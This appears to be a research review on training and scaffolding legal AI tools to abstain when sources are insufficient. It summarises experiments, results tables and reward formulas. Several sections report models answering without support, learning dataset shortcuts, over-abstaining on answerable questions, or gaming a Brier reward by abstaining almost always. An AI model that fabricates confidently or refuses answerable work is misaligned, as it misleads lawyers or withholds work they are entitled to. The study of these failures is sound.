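The next table gives hallucination accuracy on non-arguable triples, then factor recall on arguable ones, both as percentages. In the other two scenarios, accuracy was above 95% for every model and method.

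| Model | Single agent | Enhanced prompt | Two agents, no reflection | Reflective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6 / 87.5 | 86.0 / 86.9 | 87.2 / 89.6 | 94.6 / 90.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 / 76.6 | 88.9 / 67.4 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 91.7 / 88.6 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 93.7 / 93.3 | 91.3 / 87.8 | 97.7 / 93.9 | 96.5 / 94.2 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 91.0 / 90.0 | 87.8 / 91.1 | 91.8 / 95.8 | 98.1 / 96.5 |

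The method made models stop more often without making them refuse to argue in general. GPT-4o's recall was 90.3%, and a stopped argument has a recall of zero, so GPT-4o can have stopped on at most about a tenth of the arguable triples.

GPT-4o's results also show that a model can invent fewer factors and still fail to abstain. With the reflective method, the analyst greatly reduced the number of factors GPT-4o invented on the non-arguable triples, but the model still argued 87% of them when it should have argued none.

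### How much of this could ordinary code do?

A few lines of code could run both of the analyst's tests for abstention by counting the factors that two lists share and looking up who won the precedent. Since the researchers built the triples by the same rules, this program should stop on every mismatched and non-arguable triple and on none of the arguable ones. It would beat the best result in the table without needing a second model.

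The gain in stopping must come mainly from the analyst, because two agents without reflection almost never stopped and the polisher's report has no field for abstention. But Zhang and Ashley did not test the analyst without the polisher, or give a single agent the analyst's exact rules. The analyst's prompt states both conditions, tells the analyst to check them first, and includes two examples of a correct stop, so some of the improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than from the extra agent.

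The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage. The published drafting prompt instructs the model to say clearly when it cannot make a valid argument, but does not include the word "TERMINATE", the only response that counted as a stop. If the single agent used that prompt unchanged, it could have declined in other words and scored zero. The prompt's sample argument is also unfaithful, because it attributes two factors to the current case, F5 and F12, that are not in that case's list of factors.

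The polisher seems to add less. Recall with reflection was less than one point higher than with two agents alone for three of the four models, and six points higher for GPT-4o-mini.

Code can replace the analyst here only because the cases are already written as lists. In a real dispute, someone has to read the record and decide whether a locked filing cabinet counts as a security measure. A model could do that and leave the comparison to code, but any fact it invented while reading could create a false match. The mismatched scenario also shows that a rigid rule can stop too soon. Its precedents are arranged in the same way as those in the three-ply test's reordered set, where the model was supposed to argue from them.

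### Stopping a repeated search

When a legal research tool finds too little, it can search again with a better query. *Legal-R1* (2026) divides this work among three agents. A "lawyer" identifies the missing evidence and decides when to stop searching, an "assistant" searches the legal databases, and a "judge" writes the answer. The system outperformed other retrieval systems on Chinese legal benchmarks.

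*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) describes a system that can abstain. The system labels each retrieved document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant and keeps all the labels in a shared pool. After each round, a model looks for gaps and conflicts in the pool and writes the next query. If important gaps remain after the last round, the model should say that it cannot answer. With up to five rounds, the system answered 61% of one set of general questions correctly, compared with 42% for a single search. The researchers measured only correct answers, so their results don't show whether the system abstains at the right times.

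Other evidence suggests that models stop searching too early in some cases and too late in others. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding that search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Continuing to search without success can also lower scores. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), models averaged 26.1 when they answered without searching, but only 6.2 when they searched a collection with every supporting document removed.

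Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, examined why agents keep querying a failing tool. They gave agents general questions and a search tool that sometimes returned unrelated paragraphs. Each agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. When the researchers asked whether a failing tool's latest result was useful, the agents correctly called it useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions.

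Instructions did little to make models stop. When the prompt told four open models to answer after five useless results in a row, two partly followed the rule and two did not. Showing three small models a running count of useless results did not make them stop based on that count. When small models were told how many actions they could take, they did not stop until the last one, and they took twice as long to stop when the researchers doubled the limit.

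After five useless results, a program removed every action except answering. This worked, raising the success rate of all four open models and that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from 50% to 60%. The limit of five suited this experiment, in which a failing search either recovered within three attempts or never did, but a legal database would need its own limit.

When the agents in this experiment stopped searching, the program made them answer from memory rather than abstain, because an unanswered question counted as wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, forced to answer after five useless results, was right on 114 of 284 questions. That is a good result in a quiz, but in a brief it would mean 170 unsourced wrong answers. A legal tool should use the same trigger to make the model report a failed search, though Zhang, Wan and colleagues did not test that version.

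Useless results are also harder to recognise when they are on topic, as they often are in law. In the condition closest to this, the tool returned the right pages without the sentences containing the answer. The models recognised between 76% and 97% of these results as useless, and enforcing the rule still raised their success.

A program can also stop a model when its reasoning expresses too much doubt. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 phrases that signal doubt, such as "impossible to determine". Every 250 tokens, a program divides the number of these phrases by the length of the reasoning so far, and halts the model if the result exceeds a limit. The program sets this limit by conformal prediction, using the highest value reached on each of a set of answerable questions. It then wrongly halts the model on no more than a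 chosen share, such as 5%, of similar answerable questions. The method worked best in mathematics. It requires access to the model's reasoning, which some providers hide.

### A procedure for a drafting tool

These results suggest a procedure in which models read and write, while a program decides whether drafting may begin. The table describes each step and the evidence for it.

| Step | What the tool does | Experimental support |
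|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract facts | A model lists the relevant facts, each with a page reference and a short quotation. Code confirms that the quotation is on that page. | Text search reliably finds exact quotations. These studies do not test extraction from full trial records. |
| 2. Test the support | For each point the argument has to establish, a model proposes facts and authorities. Code checks that no point is empty. | Partial. A separate check greatly increased correct stops in trade secret arguments, but the factors were already in lists. |
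| 3. Draft or stop | The program allows drafting only on points that passed step 2. | Partial. Enforced stopping beat written instructions in searches on general questions. |
| 4. Check each claim | A second model compares every claim in the draft with the original source. | Good for finding errors, but incomplete. Even GPT-5 missed some unsupported citations and raised many false alarms. |
| 5. Report gaps | The tool lists the points it left out, what it searched and what it did not find. | Preliminary. Some models reported gaps well in Tallam's invented tasks. |

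Suppose a lawyer had used such a tool for the Sandoval brief and asked it to describe the shooter's clothing. If no witness mentioned clothing, step 1 would return no quotation, and step 2 would leave the point empty. The program would stop the model from writing the paragraph, and the gap report would record that the transcript contains no such testimony.

Step 2 needs the most care. Code can detect when a point has no facts attached, but a model or a lawyer has to judge whether the attached facts are enough. If the extraction misses a page of testimony, the tool will abstain when it should have argued. The gap report should therefore name the missing point precisely, so a lawyer who remembers the testimony can supply the page number and run the step again.

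Step 4 should use the transcript and the opinions themselves, because a check against the list from step 1 would repeat any mistake in that list. If step 4 removes a claim, the program should return to step 2, since the argument may have depended on that claim. None of these studies tests all five steps together, so a firm should first run the tool on old cases, including some in which the record does not support the requested argument.

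## Training models to use the source and to abstain

Besides changing the prompt or the surrounding program, developers can train the model itself to rely on its documents and to abstain when they do not contain the answer. This can greatly reduce unsupported answers, but the results depend on which training examples and rewards developers choose. A model can also learn to abstain in response to some other cue, such as the type of document, without checking whether the answer is there.

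### Preference pairs and explicit rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training instead uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. For instance, if a question asks what sentence the accused received and the passages do not give it, the better response is that the passages are insufficient, and the worse one is "five years". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. It does not need a separate reward model, because the trained model's own probabilities can be used to score responses.

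In reinforcement learning with explicit rewards, the developer assigns a numerical reward to each kind of response, such as a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

### A reward model for legal answers

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, applied preference training to law. They started from Butler and Butler's 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each of which comes with a passage that answers it. They then built preference pairs in four steps:

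1. They gave each question six contexts of ten passages. Three contexts contained the answering passage and nine others. The other three left out that passage and everything else from its topic. Within each group of three, they picked the filler passages at random, by keyword search or with an embedding model.
2. Four open models answered every question from every context, which produced 2,400 responses.
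3. GPT-OSS-120B, acting as an LLM judge, labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention. It labelled the attempts for faithfulness, correctness and completeness.
4. The researchers compared the four responses to each question and context two at a time. If the context contained the answer, an attempt beat an abstention. Between two attempts, the more faithful one won, then the correct one, then the complete one. If the context lacked the answer, an abstention beat an attempt and nothing else counted.

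Most of the 3,600 comparisons were ties, which the researchers discarded. The remaining 1,220 pairs make up LegalRewardBench.

| What decided the preference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Attempt beat abstention (context contained the answer) | 610 |
| Abstention beat attempt (context lacked the answer) | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

A lawyer might dispute the order of the labels. When the context contains the answer, any attempt ranks above an abstention, even an attempt that contradicts the passages. This ranking is wrong for anyone who considers a false statement of law worse than an unnecessary lookup.

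No lawyer checked the labels either. Three other LLM judges reproduced 91.7% of the preferences and reversed 1.2%, so the pairs do not depend much on the choice of judge. However, the judges could share the same mistakes.

The four models were less likely to abstain correctly when the search returned something relevant. They correctly abstained 95% of the time with random passages, but only 74% of the time with passages from the keyword search or the embedding model.

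### Short abstentions and long answers

To score a response, DPO adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. Each logarithm is negative unless the probability is 100%, so extra tokens lower the total. If a model gives every token a probability of 70%, whose logarithm is −0.36, an abstention of 12 tokens scores −4.3 and an answer of 104 tokens scores −37. Those are the average lengths in the 347 pairs where abstaining was right, so the bias towards short responses favours the correct choice there. But abstentions were just as short in the 610 pairs where abstaining was wrong, so the bias favours the wrong choice in those pairs. In both cases, length can decide which response scores higher, regardless of what the passages contain.

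When scoring the legal pairs, Franzone and colleagues divided the total by the number of tokens, which would give the two responses in the example equal scores. They also had Ministral-8B, a small open model, rewrite the short responses to be about as long as the others. They then trained Ministral-8B on different sets of pairs. The table shows how often it gave the better response the higher score; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

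| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal, as first built | 61.9% |
| General | 67.6% |
| General and legal, as first built | 66.0% |
| Legal, length-balanced | 81.8% |
| General and legal, length-balanced | 84.9% |

The general pairs, which come from an existing benchmark with no legal focus, helped more than the original legal pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on just the better responses added only about two points on the test pairs, probably because that method does nothing to lower the score of the worse response.

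Accuracy rose to 84.9% partly because Ministral-8B rewrote the test pairs with the same prompts as the training pairs, so training on rewritten pairs also taught the model what the test would look like. On the 156 test pairs, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. The 84.9% also covers 124 development pairs, which are not in the study's list of rewriting runs. If the same scoring applies throughout, the published figures imply that accuracy on those pairs still rose from about 63% to about 77%, less than half the gain on the test pairs.

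The rewriting also changed the training signal in half of the legal pairs, those where the worse response was a short abstention. Ministral-8B replaced these abstentions with confident answers from general knowledge. The pairs now compare a faithful answer with an unfaithful one, which is useful, but they no longer penalise over-abstention. The general pairs partly make up for this. On general test pairs where the context supported an answer, the fully trained model preferred the answer 93% of the time, up from 74%. Where the context did not support one, it preferred the abstention 78% of the time, up from 30%. Each figure comes from only about 50 pairs.

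It remained weak on completeness. The researchers read 40 remaining errors, and in 55% of them it rated a bare conclusion above an answer with the necessary exceptions and qualifications. A drafting model trained on such scores could learn to state holdings without their conditions.

### From Victoria to the United States

Franzone and colleagues also tested the trained model on American law. On 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions whose answer was "yes" and 0.3% of those whose answer was "no". After training, it was right on 60.7% of the "yes" questions and 74.2% of the "no" questions. Training made it better at telling the two apart but worse on the "yes" questions.

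On 117 bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%. That is five more correct answers, which could easily be chance. Two Qwen models trained the same way gained between zero and three points on each American test. Every question in these tests comes with a passage that supports an answer, so the results do not show whether abstention carries over to American law.

These figures all measure how well a model scores finished responses. The researchers did not test whether the trained models write better legal answers, or whether another model trained with their scores would. To test the second question, a developer would have to train a drafting model with the scores and count the unsupported statements in its drafts.

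### Learning to recognise the dataset

Zhang, Peng and colleagues, who built PFaithBench, trained models to produce the right response themselves. The questions were general, not legal. In their main experiments, they used these rewards:

| Response | Context sufficient | Context insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

The first training set took its answerable and unanswerable examples from different datasets, one that required combining several documents and one that used a single passage. The second, used for comparison, included both a sufficient and an insufficient context for each question. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's over-answering rate, followed by its over-abstention rate.

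| Training examples | Tested on several documents | Tested on a single passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% / 6.5% | 45.4% / 6.0% |
| Answerable: several documents. Unanswerable: single passage | 63.4% / 2.6% | 1.4% / 61.7% |
| Answerable: single passage. Unanswerable: several documents | 3.3% / 95.6% | 83.2% / 1.1% |
| Both contexts for every question | 18.1% / 10.6% | 13.7% / 7.7% |

When the answerable and unanswerable training examples came from different datasets, Llama mostly learned which dataset called for an answer. When the unanswerable examples all had several documents, it abstained on almost every such question, including 95.6% of those it could have answered. A test built from the same mismatched sources would have made this model look excellent. A law firm could make the same mistake by taking its answerable examples from contracts and its unanswerable ones from case law.

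Qwen3-4B's over-answering and over-abstention changed much less with the mismatched sources, and its strict accuracy (answering correctly from the sufficient context and abstaining on the insufficient one) mostly improved. Paired contexts still gave it the best results.

For Llama, paired training reduced over-answering from 49% to 14% on average across the four parts of PFaithBench, while over-abstention rose from 9% to 12%. Strict accuracy rose from 33% to 64%, which is about as high as the best untrained model's. The gains extended to two parts of the benchmark whose source dataset was not in the training data. This is good evidence that training can reduce over-answering without an equal increase in over-abstention.

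Even with pairing, the trained model could learn a shortcut. For single passages, the sufficient context was the original text, and another model removed the answer from it to make the insufficient context. The trained model could learn to notice signs of editing, such as an abrupt transition. The new parts of the benchmark would not reveal this because the researchers edited them in the same way, so checking for it would require a test on naturally incomplete documents.

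### The mix of examples and the price of an error

Zhang, Peng and colleagues also varied the share of answerable examples. These are Llama-3.1-8B's results, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark.

| Answerable examples | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 74% | 0% |
| 25% | 16% | 16% | 53% |
| 50% | 13% | 14% | 62% |
| 75% | 37% | 6% | 49% |
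| 100% | almost 100% | 0% | under 1% |

Training on a balanced mix of answerable and unanswerable examples worked best. Training only on answerable examples almost eliminated abstention, even though the prompt still told the model to abstain when the context was insufficient.

The rewards matter too. Let *s* be the probability that the context is sufficient, and *c* the chance of answering correctly if it is. Under the reward table above, answering has an expected reward of sc − (1 − s), and abstaining has one of 1 − 2s. A model does better by answering when

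s > 2 / (3 + c)

If the model would always misread the passage, *c* is zero. Even then, it should answer whenever it is more than 67% sure that the passage contains an answer, because a wrong answer earns 0 and an unnecessary abstention earns −1.

The researchers also tested rewards of −1 for both errors. This changes the threshold to 1 / (1 + c), so a model with a 50% chance of reading the passage correctly (c = 0.5) should answer only if the probability that the passage is sufficient is at least 67%, compared with 57% under the original rewards. A model that would certainly misread the passage should never answer. These rewards are closer to what a lawyer needs, but they made the mix of examples matter more. With 25% answerable examples, Llama's over-abstention on one part of the benchmark was 52%, compared with 11% under the original rewards.

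### Earlier fine-tuning for honesty

Before reinforcement learning became common for this purpose, researchers mostly used supervised fine-tuning. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, a 2024 method in which the developer asks the model a set of questions and then trains it on the correct answers. Each answer ends with "I am sure" if the model originally got it right and "I am unsure" if it did not. The model should learn to express doubt about questions like those it got wrong, and software can treat "unsure" as an abstention.

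Other researchers used DPO to train models to admit ignorance rather than give a wrong answer. According to *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), fine-tuning for abstention can leave a model either too cautious or still prone to hallucination.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured the downside of caution in two models trained with the Trust-Align method. Its questions test the models' use of retrieved passages and memorised knowledge together.

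| | 3B model, before → after | 7B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained when it should have | 35.7% → 89.3% | 57.0% → 89.7% |
| Answered correctly when the question was answerable | 49.1% → 22.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |

After training, each model attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions, yet it had not become much better at declining the ones it would have got wrong. Before training, the 3B model had correctly answered 43.2% of the questions it later declined, not far below its 49.1% on all answerable questions. For the 7B model, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%.

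*DeclineCraft* tests these models on a task they were not trained for. The test uses memorised knowledge, which may put a model trained to rely on documents at a disadvantage.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can score abstention separately from right and wrong answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In its experiments, a reward that distinguished only between right and wrong answers soon drove abstention almost to zero, while the three-way reward preserved it. Kirichenko and colleagues found a related effect in Tülu, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The stage that used reinforcement learning with checkable answers made abstention worse.

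As *TIAR* (2026) points out, the three-way reward fixes the confidence threshold at 50%, the same as Anthropic's net score. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which uses medical exam questions among others, makes the reward for abstaining, *r*, adjustable. The threshold is then (1 + *r*)/2, so a 75% threshold requires an *r* of 0.5 and a 90% threshold requires 0.8.

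Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when the model seldom finds the right answer. If five of eight attempts are wrong (−1 each) and three are abstentions (0 each), the average reward is −0.63, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. Once all eight attempts are abstentions, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question, even if it could have found the answer with further training.

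*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) offers a partial remedy for models that decline to answer whenever their sources look imperfect. The remedy is to add irrelevant passages to training contexts that contain the answer, so that the model practises answering despite them. This would suit legal research, where a search usually returns several irrelevant cases along with the right one.

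Developers can also reward a model for explaining why it can't answer. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model earns 0.3 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly identifies what is missing. To earn the full reward on an incomplete benefits claim, the model would have to ask, for example, whether the worker had objected to the pay cut. On answerable questions, though, *Abstain-R1* again gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for an unnecessary abstention.

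### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to train the model to always answer and state its confidence, so that users can decide later how much confidence to require. A law firm could then require 95% confidence for a filing and 60% for a list of leads, without retraining the model.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models this way by combining a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the result:

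Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while reporting 95% gives only 0.24. In general, if an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports *p* as its confidence, and that reward is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets a higher expected reward for finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

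Without the term for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Something like this may have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). After training with a Brier reward on mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B abstained on 98.8% of them, up from 3.1%. It abstained on 97.5% of even the easy problems, so its abstentions are almost no guide to what it could solve. A logarithmic calibration reward had the same effect, but a variant of it kept abstention below 1%. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) concludes on theoretical grounds that these rewards must give correctness more weight than calibration.

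### Uncertainty or a surface pattern

Some training does seem to connect abstention to a real signal inside the model. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) changed when a reasoning model abstains by training it on a single example, far too little to teach it to recognise missing information in general. Probes showed that the original model could already detect missing premises, and training left this ability unchanged. After training, however, the model's written reasoning overrode this signal almost ten times less often. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models often answer even when their internal activity distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

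Other training produces abstention that works only on data similar to the training data. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal activity of unchanged models. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on one dataset caught only 8% of the unanswerable questions in another. A classifier trained on a different dataset wrongly abstained on 70% to 91% of answerable questions in other datasets. With a 7-billion-parameter model, these failures disappeared, and the 8% detection rate rose to 85%. A larger model may therefore help, though this is only one comparison.

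*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that when models were trained on questions about dates and time, only some of their ability to abstain carried over to other subjects, and that reinforcement learning made them overconfident. Models can also answer "I don't know" to problems they are able to solve, as Ling and colleagues found with prompts, so developers cannot treat the phrase as proof of uncertainty.

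Most reinforcement learning for abstention uses tasks in which a missing premise or a wrong answer is easy to establish, according to the survey of earlier work in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026). Legal tasks are harder to label because whether several opinions support an argument is often a matter of judgement. If the labels treat one lawyer's view as the only right answer, the model will learn that view.

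A legal developer could start with clearer cases by taking an opinion that decides a point and removing the paragraphs that decide it. The original and edited versions would form a pair with the same court, parties and style. The test should use areas of law that were absent from training, along with real searches that found nothing useful.

### The cost in general ability

Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that their training did not harm general ability, based on seven tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. This holds for Llama-3.1-8B, which matched or beat its original scores on six of the tests after paired training. Qwen3-4B scored lower on five, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with about 12,000 questions, fell from 34.9% to 31.0%. That drop is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The losses were small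 compared with the gain in abstention, but none of the tests involves drafting legal arguments.

### What AI companies report

AI companies now teach models to use the source and to abstain as part of ordinary training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5-mini to admit uncertainty, so its frequent abstentions on SimpleQA were intentional. Anthropic made honesty and fewer hallucinations core training objectives for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic tested factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", which presumably concern the material a user provides. The summary reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

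Later system cards report less uniform results. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes hallucination as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. But its card for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These are the companies' own evaluations, and a better score on a new model does not show which part of its training caused the improvement. The Opus 5 finding also means a lawyer cannot rely on a confident tone, even from a model trained for honesty.
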